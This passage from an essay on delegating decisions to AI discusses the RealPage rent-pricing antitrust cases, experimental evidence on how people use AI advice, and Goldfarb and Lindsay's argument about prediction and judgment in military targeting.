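Competition law usually targets agreements, so the most important American cases concern competitors who use the same software, which can act as the hub of a cartel even if they never speak to one another. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. It alleged that the software used private data from competing landlords and that RealPage encouraged its clients to accept recommendations automatically. In the terms of Csaszar and colleagues, automatic acceptance moves a program from the second tier to the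 third.

The cases had mostly ended in settlements by late 2026. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court had approved nearly $360 million for tenants, although a legal expert warned that this might not settle the issue of pricing algorithms. The Justice Department also pursued the software's users and reached a settlement with one large property manager (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). RealPage settled with the department too, but several states continued their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

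In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip, holding that competitors do not restrain trade merely because each of them buys the same pricing program. The plaintiffs in that appeal did not argue that the program passed confidential data between hotels. The sharing of confidential data between competitors is central to the accusations against RealPage.

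New York forbade landlords to use technology that lets them fix rents, but RealPage won a preliminary injunction against the law. Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that the state's attorney general then asked the court to reconsider. A California law in force since January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms in every industry.

These cases and laws largely treat the software as a tool, since they hold the companies that use or sell it responsible. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad, a senior US Justice Department official, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." In his view, a company whose staff don't understand its pricing technology can't claim to take competition law seriously.

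The harder case is when each firm has its own program and the programs learn separately to keep prices high, with no agreement or shared data. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that adopting such software independently would not break competition law in most countries. They suggest that authorities could inspect the pricing rules in a program's code, or test the program in simulated markets and reject it if it punishes price cuts. Inspecting code won't work for a language model, because nobody writes its pricing rule down. A simulated test could still catch it, but a small change in its instructions might change the result.

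So far, liability has done little to answer Gwern's argument. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage restricts the age and kind of data that the software may use, but it doesn't require a person to set the rent.

### What people do with AI advice

Keeping a person in charge helps only if the person uses the advice well. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, while the combination did better at creating content such as text.

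Gans's arithmetic shows how advice can turn into delegated decisions. If a manager is right less often than the AI and follows it only some of the time, without knowing when it is likely to be wrong, their joint accuracy falls between hers and the AI's. The advice makes her more accurate, but the firm would do better to let the AI decide alone. To beat the AI, she has to overrule it mostly when it is wrong. The meta-analysis found that combining people with AI tended to improve performance where the people were better than the AI to begin with, perhaps because they could judge when to trust it.

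This supports Gwern's point about chess, but only for tasks whose answers researchers can score. For a new depot, nobody knows in advance whether the owners or the software would be right more often.

The advice itself looks less useful in experiments on strategic tasks. Kanis and colleagues (2026) studied how people understand a strategic problem when they are short of time or have a language model to help. According to Csaszar and colleagues' summary, time pressure made people consider fewer aspects of the problem, but in as much depth as before. The language model made them consider more aspects in less depth. Neither made them better at predicting which choice would turn out well. An owner who asks a model about the depot might end up with twenty considerations instead of five and no better idea of which one matters. People also risked feeling that the resulting strategy was less their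 own.

Better design might reduce these problems. Camuffo and colleagues (2026) built Aristotle, a system of cooperating AI agents that helps people develop and test a theory of how their business could succeed. They describe the trade-offs in its design and how it changed users' reasoning, beliefs and strategies. But a change in beliefs isn't necessarily an improvement, and it takes longer to find out whether the new strategies earn more.

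One way to design such a system is to have the model propose analogies and a person judge them. In Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam's study, language models rarely missed a useful analogy between business problems but also proposed many misleading ones. People overlooked good analogies but seldom misused them. A haulier could therefore ask a model for twenty industries with similar problems and discard most of them herself, if she has time to think about all twenty.

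The clearest evidence about real firms comes from Kenya. In a study of 640 small-business owners, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some an AI adviser on WhatsApp, based on GPT-4, and the others an ordinary business guide. After several months, average performance was no different between the two groups. But with the AI adviser, owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by roughly 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the study, while those who had been struggling did about 8 to 10% worse. The researchers initially suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems.

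The model in that experiment is now old, and a stronger one might give fewer bad suggestions. But users were free to ignore its advice, and some still lost money by following it. Having the final decision did not protect the people who most needed help, probably because judging business advice takes some of the same skill as running a business.

### Prediction and judgment in war

Military planners face the same question with much more at stake. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI will make people more important in war. They regard machine learning as an easy way to make predictions, which means using known information to fill in what is missing. A decision also requires judgment about what the possible outcomes are worth. As prediction gets easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable because predictions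 are of little use without them.

Suppose a system estimates the probability $p$ that a vehicle is carrying a missile launcher. Destroying a launcher is worth $B$ to the commander, and destroying a civilian vehicle by mistake costs $C$. An attack is worthwhile only if

$$pB>(1-p)C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If the commander considers killing civilians by mistake four times as bad as a successful attack is good, the system must be more than 80% sure of the target to justify attacking. If she considers it nineteen times as bad, the system must be more than 95% sure. A 90% estimate therefore justifies the attack in the first case but not in the second. Better sensors can improve the estimate, but they can't determine how bad it is to kill civilians.

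Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies can automate a task when they have good data and agree on what they want, as they often do in logistics. When the data are good but the judgments are difficult, people and machines should work together. When the data are poor, automation is premature even if the goal is clear. Strategic decisions in war usually involve poor data and difficult judgments, so they should stay with people. An enemy will also try to hide, plant false signals or corrupt the data, much as KataGo's attackers searched for positions it had never learned to handle.

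The usual objection is that this division of labour won't work in combat. Nobody can weigh the value of a target against the risk to civilians in the few seconds before a missile arrives, so the person on duty either trusts the machine or acts too late. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

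The number of decisions can have the same effect as their speed. Gwern wrote that the US Air Force had trouble finding enough people to oversee its drones and that operational pressure was turning these overseers into rubber stamps. In 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who it said had to check each target independently.

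Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that these are examples of bad organisation, and that an army which gives up judgment will fight worse. That may be true, but an army would find this out only in a war, while it can measure speed in every exercise. In peacetime, armies are therefore likely to favour speed over judgment, for the same reason that Csaszar and colleagues expect firms to delegate pricing first.

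Commanders can keep some control by making their judgments in advance. They can decide in peacetime that a system must reach 95% confidence before it recommends an attack, and they will have months to discuss the figure. But they will choose it for the war they expect. If the enemy starts to move its launchers in ambulances, the officer on duty will need to change the rule and may have 20 seconds to do it.
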